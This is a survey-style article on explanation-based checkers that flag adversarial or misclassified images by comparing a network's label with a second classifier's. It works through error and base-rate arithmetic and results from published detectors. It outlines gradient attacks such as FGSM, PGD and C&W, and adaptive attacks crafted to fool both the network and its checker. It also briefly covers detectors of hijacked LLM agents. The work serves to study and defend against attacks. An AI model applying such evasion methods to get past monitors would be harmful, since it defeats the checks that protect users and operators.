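# Explanation-based classifiers as detectors of adversarial and misclassified inputs

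## What are the two classifiers, and what is their disagreement meant to show?

Explanation-based error detection checks a neural network's answers with a second classifier. The network labels an input, usually an image. The second classifier, the checker, uses an explanation, or description of what the network's prediction is based on, to produce its own label or verdict. If the two disagree, the system flags the input. Researchers have proposed such checkers since at least 2017, some to catch images that an attacker has altered and some to catch the network's ordinary mistakes as well.

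### The network and its mistakes

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one number per class. Its last step, a function called softmax, makes these numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The class with the highest number becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses C(x) for the label that the network gives to image x and C\*(x) for the correct label. The network misclassifies x when the two differ.

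The highest probability also serves as a confidence score, and the easiest way to catch mistakes is to distrust predictions with low scores. This misses mistakes made with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, including wrong ones.

An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The attacker may aim for a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). The usual measures of the alteration's size are the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞).

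Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, by changing pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explain that if a model adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so thousands of changes too small to see add up to a large change in the sum.

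Four attacks recur in tests of checkers:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, works out how the network's loss (its error on the correct label) changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats that step many times at a smaller size and pulls the image back inside the allowed distance after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone can support.
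- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, solves an optimisation problem that trades the size of the change against a term rewarding the wrong label. The attacker can also set how confident the wrong prediction should be.

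FGSM is the weakest of these attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it understates a network's worst-case vulnerability, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark. A good result against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that a checker works.

### Three kinds of explanation and the checkers built on them

Explanation-based classifiers use both feature-level explanations, which score parts of the input, and model-level explanations, which describe what components inside the network do. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

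An attribution map is a feature-level explanation that scores each pixel's contribution to the prediction. In the simplest version, the score is a gradient, which measures how much the probability of a class would change if that pixel changed a little. SHAP, a more elaborate method, divides the credit for a prediction among the pixels. In the maps in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019), red pixels push the network towards a class and blue pixels push it away. Liu and colleagues point out that the gradient that explains a prediction also gives, with its sign reversed, the direction in which an attacker should move the image to undo the prediction.

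One way to build a checker from such maps is to train an ordinary classifier on them. Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, built a mask classifier, which receives only a mask of the important pixels and outputs a class. Amosy (2019), in *Using Explainability To Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate classifier for each class, which receives the map for the predicted label and outputs "consistent" or "inconsistent". Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, used no examples of bad explanations. They trained networks to reconstruct the explanations of unaltered images, so that an irregular explanation would stand out. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) applied maps to industrial inspection. Its method measures how much two maps of the same image overlap and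 warns when the network has probably missed a defect.

Other checkers use features inside the network that people can recognise. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) searched a face-recognition network for neurons tied to the eyes, nose, mouth and similar features. They then made a second version of the network in which those neurons count for more and the rest for less. Both versions output a person's identity, so they are easy to compare.

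Explanations can also use concepts, which are properties such as "striped" or "has a beak" that a model detects and that help to tell classes apart. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) attached a layer of concept detectors to a trained network and compared the detected concepts with those that belong to the predicted class. A prediction passes if the share of matches reaches a threshold. Their concepts have no human-assigned names. Each represents whatever one group of classes has in common and the others lack, so the concept for "cat or dog, but no zebra" might be paws or the absence of stripes.

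A concept bottleneck model first detects concepts, then computes its label from them alone. As a checker, it would therefore output a class, whereas the design of Nanda and colleagues outputs a pass or a fail. Even when its labels are accurate, its concept detectors may not respond to the properties they are named after. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines this weakness.

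### The rule and the claim behind it

All these designs use much the same rule. The system accepts the prediction if the network's label, f(x), matches the checker's label, g(x). Otherwise, it flags the input and either abstains or sends the case to a person. If the checker gives a verdict instead of a label, the system accepts the prediction when the verdict is "consistent".

Amosy illustrates the idea with two birds, and the version here adds some invented detail. For a photograph of an owl, the network outputs "owl", and the attribution map is strongest over the round face and large eyes. The checker, a second classifier trained on such maps, also outputs "owl", so the prediction stands. An attacker then alters a photograph of a peacock by amounts too small to see, and the network again outputs "owl". But the map still covers the fan of tail feathers, so the checker outputs "peacock" and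 the system flags the image.

The same flag could also arise if the attack scrambles the map, scattering the important pixels over the background, so that a checker trained on typical owl maps outputs "inconsistent". Published work describes both stable and changed maps. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the mask of an attacked image staying close to the mask of the original. Ko and Lim instead start from the observation that tiny alterations can change an explanation drastically. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* shows an automobile, attacked so that the network labels it a cat, whose map changed although the picture looks the same. Both views may be right about their own maps, since Nguyen and colleagues used a separately trained network to produce the masks, whereas SHAP computes contributions from the attacked network itself. The difference matters in practice because a stable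 mask lets the checker recover the label "peacock", while a scrambled map supports only the flag.

Some detectors that don't use explanations also treat disagreement as a warning sign. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes detectors that reduce an image's colour depth, run the same network again and treat a changed label as a sign of attack. An explanation is supposed to add a reason for the two answers to differ.

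The reason given is that people can justify a correct prediction by pointing to features they recognise, but can hardly do so for a wrong one. Tao and colleagues argue this using faces. If an attacker alters a photograph of one actor so that the network outputs another's name, the eyes, nose and mouth remain almost unchanged, so the new name cannot be based on them. Amosy compares the checker to the chair of a scientific conference, who discounts a review if the reviewer's reasons do not support the decision. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that an attacker must therefore compromise "System 1 and System 2" at the same time, borrowing psychologists' terms for fast and reflective thought.

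The claim fits attacks better than ordinary mistakes. An attack leaves the recognisable content of the picture in place, but an ordinary mistake can be based on recognisable features. Someone may take a distant heron for a stork because of its long legs and beak. A network may go wrong for the same reasons, and a checker that relies on legs and beaks would then agree with it. A network can also be right for a bad reason. Nanda and colleagues mention a prediction of "wolf" based on the snow in the background. The label may well be right, in which case flagging it for the bad reason counts as a false alarm.

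### Five possible outcomes

How useful a flag is depends on the true label, the network's label and the checker's label. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) sort the combinations into five cases, shown here for a photograph of a peacock.

| Outcome | Network | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | peacock | peacock | no flag, correctly |
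| Only the checker wrong | peacock | owl | false alarm |
| Only the network wrong | owl | peacock | true alarm |
| Both wrong, different labels | owl | heron | true alarm |
| Both wrong, same label | owl | owl | no flag: a shared error |

A true alarm is a flag on an input the network got wrong, and a false alarm is a flag on one it got right. An alarm can be true even if the checker is also wrong. If the network outputs "owl", the checker outputs "heron", and both are wrong, the system should stop, but replacing the network's label with the checker's would only swap one error for another. An operator can't tell from the flag alone which of the two classifiers failed. False alarms come from explanation noise, meaning an error or instability in the explanation or the checker while the network is right.

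Ma and Ye treat every mismatch between the true label and the network's as an adversarial example. The table rows for these mismatches also describe an unaltered photograph that the network got wrong, so a disagreement between the two classifiers is evidence of an error but cannot by itself establish an attack. Their sorting also reveals a flaw in some tests. If a test set contains only adversarial examples that fooled the network, no input falls in the first two rows of the table, and a checker that flags everything gets a perfect score.

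When both classifiers make the same error, they agree, so their disagreement cannot be used to detect it. Some designs make shared errors more likely. *AnyBottle* (2026), a recipe for building concept bottleneck models, trains the concept model to match the behaviour of an existing network. If that network relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce the shortcut and the resulting mistakes. Training the two classifiers separately does not reliably prevent shared errors, since Goodfellow and colleagues report that the same adversarial example often fools models with different designs and different training data.

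### Measuring a checker

Suppose a network labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The checker disagrees with the network on 80 of those 100 and on 90 of the 900 it got right, and each disagreement flags the image. The detection rate, the share of the network's errors that are flagged, is 80%. (In tests of attacks, it is the share of adversarial examples that are flagged.) The false-alarm rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that are flagged, is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that the network got wrong, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flags are false, even though only a tenth of the correct predictions are flagged, because there are nine times as many correct predictions as errors.

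Many checkers produce a score, such as the share of matching concepts, and flag an input when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as one half. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains it this way for the related task of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect scores give 100%.

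The bare rule has only two scores, flag and no flag, so its AUROC is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the AUROC is 85%, while the precision is only 47%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports an "error AUROC", which treats wrong predictions of any origin as the inputs to detect. Studies of attacks treat adversarial examples as the inputs to detect, so figures from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

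### What the attacker knows

How often a checker detects attacks also depends on whether the attacker prepared for it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, distinguishes attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the checker. An attacker with zero knowledge targets only the network, which is called an oblivious attack. An adaptive attack aims to defeat both the network and the checker. The attacker may have perfect knowledge of the checker, including its design and training data, or limited knowledge, knowing only its type and estimating the rest.

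Knowing about the checker is separate from knowing the network. In Amosy's tests, the attacker had full access to the network (a white-box attack) but did not know about the checker (an oblivious attack). Amosy defends this choice by arguing that most real attackers will not have direct access to the model and its defence. Nanda and colleagues also consider a more determined attacker, who searches for an alteration that changes both the network's label and the detected concepts so that they still match and the input passes the check. In the peacock example, this attacker wants the result in the last row of the table.

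## How much can a disagreement reveal, given how often each classifier errs?

Four numbers determine how much a disagreement between the network and the checker reveals. Two are their error rates, e1 for the network and e2 for the checker. The third, J, is the share of inputs that both get wrong, and the fourth, S, is the share of inputs to which both give the same wrong label. S cannot be larger than J, and J cannot be larger than either e1 or e2.

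### From error rates to flags

The network misclassifies a share e1 of inputs. The rule flags all of these except the shared errors, S, so true alarms make up e1 − S of all inputs. The checker misclassifies a share e2, and both are wrong on a share J of inputs. False alarms occur when only the checker is wrong, so they make up e2 − J. The total share flagged is e1 + e2 − J − S.

The three measures of a checker follow by division:

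- Detection rate = (e1 − S) / e1 = 1 − S/e1
- Precision = (e1 − S) / (e1 + e2 − J − S)
- False-alarm rate = (e2 − J) / (1 − e1)

The detection formula does not include the checker's own error rate. A checker that ignores the image and picks one of ten classes at random detects 90% of the network's errors, because it picks the same wrong label only one time in ten. It also flags 90% of the correct predictions, so its precision is e1, the same as flagging inputs at random. A detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate is therefore no evidence that a checker works.

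It is also hard to tell from the number of flags how many are correct. If 15% of inputs raise a flag, all the flags are false when only the checker errs, and all are true when only the network errs. Frequent disagreement is normal even among good models. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that classifiers within 5% of each other in performance disagreed on 11% to 29% of validation inputs.

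### A worked example

Suppose a network and a checker label 10,000 inputs, with e1 = 5%, e2 = 15%, J = 3% and S = 2%. The network gets 500 wrong and the checker 1,500. Both are wrong on 300, and they give the same label on 200 of those. The system raises 300 true alarms and 1,200 false ones. It detects 60% of the network's errors, but only 20% of its alarms are true.

The table compares this starting point with three variations.

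| Case | e1 | e2 | J | S | True alarms | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 300 | 1,200 | 60% | 20% |
| More accurate checker | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 300 | 200 | 60% | 60% |
| Independent errors | 5% | 15% | 0.75% | 0.08% | 492 | 1,425 | 98% | 26% |
| More accurate network | 3% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 100 | 1,200 | 33% | 8% |

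Cutting the checker's error rate to 5%, with the overlap unchanged, removes 1,000 false alarms. Precision triples and detection stays where it was.

In the third row the errors are independent, so a mistake by one classifier doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. J is then e1 × e2, or 75 inputs. With ten equally likely classes there are nine possible wrong labels, so the two classifiers choose the same wrong label on a ninth of those inputs, and only about eight of the network's errors escape detection. But precision hardly changes, because the checker still makes 1,500 mistakes and now makes more of them on inputs that the network got right.

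So detection is high when the two classifiers share few errors, and false alarms are few when the checker is accurate. The checker's accuracy also limits precision. True alarms cannot exceed e1, and at most e1 of the checker's errors can fall on inputs that the network also got wrong, so false alarms are at least e2 − e1. When the checker is less accurate than the network, precision therefore cannot exceed e1/e2. In the example, this limit is 33%, no matter how well the designer keeps the two classifiers from sharing errors.

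The last row shows what can happen when someone improves the network but not the checker. Retraining has removed 200 of the network's errors, all on inputs that the checker would have labelled correctly. The 200 shared errors remain. No more errors go undetected than before, but detection falls to 33% and precision to 8%.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed a similar but worse effect in simulated driving. They paired a neural network that drove a car with a fixed safety monitor that could brake, and tested the pair at several stages of the network's training. Between two of these stages, in the default traffic, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, while the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. With twice as many vehicles on the road and the monitor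 active, the better network crashed 18% more often than the worse one. The simulated car was crude and crashed often, so the figures do not carry over to real vehicles. But they show that a detection rate depends on both classifiers in a pair, and needs to be measured again for each new version of the network.

### What a less accurate checker is good for

In the starting case, the checker is useful even though it makes three times as many mistakes as the network and four in five of its flags are false. Flagged predictions are wrong 20% of the time, compared with 5% for all predictions. A person who reviews the 1,500 flagged inputs sees 300 of the network's errors, whereas 1,500 inputs drawn at random would contain about 75. Of the 8,500 unflagged predictions, 200 are wrong, or 2.4%. Sending 15% of the inputs to a person therefore roughly halves the error rate among the predictions the system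 accepts automatically.

A disagreement is evidence of an error only if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, or equivalently, if precision exceeds e1, the first classifier's error rate. The random guesser doesn't meet this condition because its two rates are equal. Whether the gain justifies the reviewer's time depends on how serious a missed error would be, so the answer would differ between an imaging clinic and a photo-sorting app.

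In the example, replacing the network's label with the checker's on every flagged input would introduce more errors than it corrected. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) describes a pair of classifiers with a two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, and the same kind of table shows how often each classifier is right when the two disagree. The network alone is right on a fraction e2 − J of the inputs, and the checker alone on e1 − J. In the example, the network is right on 1,200 flagged inputs and the checker on 200. On the remaining 100, both are wrong but give different labels.

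Replacing the network's label with the checker's on every flagged input would thus correct 200 predictions and make 1,200 correct ones wrong. The two labels are identical on unflagged inputs, so the system would always output the checker's label, and its error rate would be e2. The swap improves accuracy only if the checker is more accurate than the network on the inputs concerned.

That condition can hold for some inputs even if it fails overall. An attack may push the network's error rate close to 100% while the checker still gets most labels right, if the attack leaves its explanation intact. Adopting the checker's label would then make sense for the attacked images, if the operator could distinguish them from the other flagged inputs.

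### Do the two classifiers fail independently?

Independence would be very convenient. Besides giving high detection, it would let an operator measure error rates without knowing a single correct label. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show how for classifiers with two classes. Two wrong answers are then always the same answer, so S equals J, and a pair agrees on a share a = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2J of the inputs. If the errors are independent, J = e1 × e2, and the equation rearranges to

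2a − 1 = (1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2).

The agreement rate of one pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns, their error rates. Three classifiers form three pairs and give three equations with three unknowns, which have an exact solution if the classifiers err independently and all three beat chance. For example, if classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 81.5% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 86%, and 2 and 3 on 78%, their error rates must be 5%, 15% and 10%. But Platanios and colleagues say that errors are not independent in most practical applications, and they devote the rest of their paper to methods that tolerate some dependence.

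One reason the two classifiers' errors are dependent is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 images are blurred. The network errs on 41% of these and the checker on 60%. For the other 9,000, the rates are 1% and 10%. Overall, the network is wrong on 500 images and the checker on 1,500, as before. Even if the two err independently within each group, both are wrong on 246 blurred images and 9 clear ones, or 255 in total. This is more than three times the 75 expected if their errors were independent across all 10,000 images.

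Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote or comparison catches mistakes. With two versions, this is the disagreement rule. The flap controls of the Airbus A310, for instance, ran two programs on separate processors and disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set amount. Engineers calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

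Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out common faults. All 27 then ran on one million further random cases, and the experimenters compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

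Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher cannot account for the overlap.

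About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The specification was not at fault in either case. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers.

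Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already stressed that the result concerned one small program and did not prove the method useless. A recent repetition supports them on both counts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs, written by different agents and in different programming languages, drew the wrong circle around three points.

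Voting among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit, though, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a trio easily outvote it. The worst trio failed 419 times, barely fewer than the 429 failures at the 95th percentile of single programs. So voting removed the isolated mistakes but not the common one when two of the three programs shared it.

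Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on a wider range of 224 programming problems. Different models wrote visibly different programs, but these failed on the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance, and voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would allow. Similarly, a checker that works differently from the classifier it checks may still fail on the same inputs.

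For a checker, it also matters whether programs that fail together give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values was wrong, so two programs that failed together may have produced different wrong outputs. Their result is therefore evidence about J but not about S.

Evidence on S comes from language models that answer multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, most of whose questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*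 (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models in that study scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%, which is another caution against overruling the better classifier.

These figures correspond to S/J, which is 67% in the starting case of the worked example and 11% in the independent one. The starting case is more realistic, at least for models of this kind. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. If the same is true of checkers, a more accurate checker raises fewer false alarms but may also repeat more of the network's mistakes. Designers of explanation-based checkers hope that using the explanation prevents this increase in shared errors, but only counting those errors can show whether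 it does.

### When attacks are rare

By the same arithmetic, precision can be much lower for a checker that looks for attacks, because attacks may be very rare. Suppose that every attack fools the network, that the network gets all unaltered inputs right, and that a checker has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks, and the checker flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 unaltered inputs. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 10,080, or 0.9%.

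In general, if π is the share of attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| Share of attacks among inputs | Precision with d = 90%, f = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

Tests of detectors often use one adversarial example for each unaltered image, which puts them in the top row. Detection and false-alarm rates measured on such a set remain valid for other mixtures of inputs, since each rate describes only one kind of input. Precision and overall accuracy do not, because both depend on the mixture. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision for rare threats but warns that it misleads when the test set contains too many of them. AUROC cannot reveal this problem, since it does not depend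 on the mixture.

A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still have low precision when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.88, but with attacks in 2% of runs its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, its calculated precision was 0.4%. It also flagged 39% of the harmless runs that were easy to mistake for attacks, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. A test set full of easy images would likewise make a checker look better than it is.

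Within the checker itself, only a lower false-alarm rate can raise precision much. In the example, raising detection from 90% to 100% lifts precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. Raising precision to 50% with detection still at 90% takes a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. *PASA* (2024), a detector of adversarial images that uses attribution maps, sets its thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the 1% setting would give a precision of only 9%, even with perfect detection.

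Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. If 20 of a million daily records were suspicious, a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson expected operators to ignore a system that was usually wrong. He cited research on power stations and factories in which people lost faith in alarms when half were false, though no comparable experiments had yet been done on intrusion detection.

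Ordinary mistakes are easier to detect precisely because they are more common. If the network errs on 5% of unaltered inputs, the same 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate give a precision of 32%. A checker may therefore be worth running to catch the network's own errors even where its flags are almost no evidence of an attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests running checks only on high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and a false alarm requires at most a phone call.

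## Can a classifier that sees only the explanation check the network's answer?

In the simplest version of the idea, Nguyen and colleagues pass an image through an attention model, which outputs a mask of the important pixels, and give only the mask to a second classifier, the checker. The checker chooses among the same classes as the network, so comparing their labels needs no threshold.

During training, the attention model learns which pixels are important by covering parts of an image with random noise and measuring how much the network's loss rises. Pixels that matter more get higher values in the mask. After training, the attention model produces a mask from the image alone, without using the label the network predicted.

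### A label from the mask alone

Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They attacked the network with FGSM, C&W and JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, which alters a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most affect the output. The attacks had little effect on the masks. The checker gave the mask the same label before and after the attack for 86% of FGSM examples, 88% of JSMA examples and 99.7% of C&W examples.

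The check detected 87.8% of FGSM attacks, 96.0% of JSMA attacks and 86.0% of C&W attacks. But only 61.4% of the unaltered images passed, a false-alarm rate of about 39%. If one input in 100 were an FGSM attack, only about 2% of the flagged inputs would be attacks.

Guessing one of ten classes at random would detect 90% of the attacks, so high detection rates alone are weak evidence that the masks carry information. The false alarm rate is better evidence, because it is below the 90% that random guessing would produce on clean images. Averaging the detection rate with the share of clean images passed gives an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, depending on the attack.

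The false alarms come from the checker's own mistakes. It labelled 60% of the clean masks correctly, while the network labelled 82% of the images correctly. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the masks the checker got wrong did not resemble the usual masks of their class, and some looked like masks of a different class.

Bad masks probably explain most of the missed C&W attacks as well. Almost no masks changed their label under C&W, yet 14% of the attacks went undetected. In nearly all of these cases, then, the checker must already have given the clean mask the same wrong label that the attack later produced. If the checker's mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would happen for only 4% or 5% of images. The attack seems to push images towards classes that the checker also tends to confuse with the correct one.

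Nguyen and colleagues then removed the images with bad masks and repeated the test on the remaining 60%. Every score rose to 100%, as the checker passed all clean images, flagged all attacks and recovered the original label each time. Much of this follows from the selection, because the checker labels the clean masks of the remaining images correctly by definition. A clean image can therefore cause a false alarm only if the network mislabels it. A successful attack makes the network give a wrong label, so the system flags the attack whenever the checker still gives the correct one.

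In the experiment, the selected masks always kept their correct labels. About one mask in eight in the full set changed its label under FGSM and JSMA, so those changes must have been concentrated among the masks that were bad to begin with. This is useful to know about good masks, but an operator cannot repeat the selection without knowing the correct label of every image.

### Is the explanation normal for this label?

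Later designs mostly gave up on recovering a label from the explanation. They judge whether the explanation is normal for the label that the network has given. A separate classifier for each class can do this, as in Amosy's system, EXAID. Each one needs examples of good and bad explanations for its class. The good ones are SHAP maps of images that the network labelled correctly. For the bad ones, Amosy considers three sources:

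- Wrong negatives are maps from the network's own mistakes. A well-trained network makes few, and they cover only the classes that it tends to confuse.
- Adversarial negatives are maps from attacked images. They are easy to produce but may teach the classifier the marks of one particular attack.
- Other-class negatives exploit the fact that SHAP can explain any label, including those the network did not choose. A correctly labelled car also yields a map for "dog", and the dog classifier learns to reject it. Each such image in a ten-class problem supplies nine bad examples.

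Amosy trained one version of EXAID without adversarial negatives and another with maps from strong FGSM attacks. The tests used FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of street-level photos of house numbers. For small alterations, EXAID's AUROC was typically over 0.90, compared with about 0.70 for earlier detectors, which look for unusual activity inside the network. For large alterations, the earlier detectors did about as well as EXAID, and slightly better on SVHN.

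EXAID was worse at detecting images that did not belong to any of the network's classes. When Amosy showed house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, EXAID's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best specialised method. For a network trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 0.81 and 0.91.

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* uses one detector for all classes and applies SHAP to a different part of the network, the last hidden layer, whose neurons represent larger features than single pixels do. With 64 neurons and ten classes, each CIFAR-10 image yields 640 SHAP values. A small neural network trained to separate clean from attacked images by these values reached an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

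The scores were almost the same, 0.965 and 0.973, for attacks that were not in the detector's training data. This test was milder than it sounds, because the experimenters withheld only one combination of attack method and distance measure at a time. For example, a C&W attack measured by L2 could be absent from training while another version of C&W remained.

Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, used ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They found that SHAP values were generally larger for clean images than for attacked ones, as if the network had less evidence for its wrong answers. Two standard classifiers trained on SHAP values told clean from attacked images with 99.0% to 99.9% accuracy. The test set had nearly equal numbers of both, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 2%. But all the attacks in training and testing came from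 one family, the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, with one setting for the size of the change, so the result does not show how well the classifiers would detect other attacks.

A detector does not have to be trained on attacks. Ko and Lim trained one reconstruction network per class on plain gradient maps of clean MNIST digits, and they flag an input when its rebuilt map is distorted enough. Averaged over the ten digits, AUROC was 0.96 for FGSM and 0.99 for PGD at the usual attack strength. At half that strength, AUROC fell to 0.93 and 0.97 in their detailed results.

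Ko and Lim also report accuracies of up to 99%, but their data were unbalanced. The strongest PGD attack produced 69,823 adversarial examples, compared with 10,000 clean digits, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 87%. Another weakness is that they used MNIST, which Amosy left out on the grounds that attacks on such simple images are unusually easy to spot.

*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines five kinds of attribution map. Each class has five detectors, one per kind of map, and the image is flagged if any detector classifies its map as abnormal. The idea is that an attacker who makes one map look normal will probably leave a trace in another. One version uses classifiers trained on attacked images, and another uses networks that rebuild the maps of clean images, as Ko and Lim's networks do.

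Both versions detected between 98% and 100% of attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. These are the best figures among designs of this type with both rates reported. The detection rates come from 100 adversarial examples per attack, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of 97%. Every attack was targeted at the next class in the list.

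Combining detectors in this way adds up their false alarms. In the rebuilding version, Vardhan and colleagues limited each detector to 0.2% false alarms on validation images, so that five together would stay near 1%. They also tried plain gradient maps, but dropped them because the maps performed unacceptably on validation images. The strict limit may explain why this result disagrees with Ko and Lim's. A map can have a good AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, and still detect little at the few thresholds where the false alarm rate is tolerable.

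| Source | Explanation | Images | Detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | attention mask | CIFAR-10 | 86–96% | 39% |
| Amosy | SHAP, pixels | CIFAR-10, SVHN | AUROC above 0.90 for small alterations | AUROC only |
| *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* | SHAP, last hidden layer | CIFAR-10, MNIST | AUROC 0.97 | high detection of most attacks at 5% |
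| Saito and Wang | SHAP, pixels | ImageNet | accuracy 99.0–99.9% | at most about 2% |
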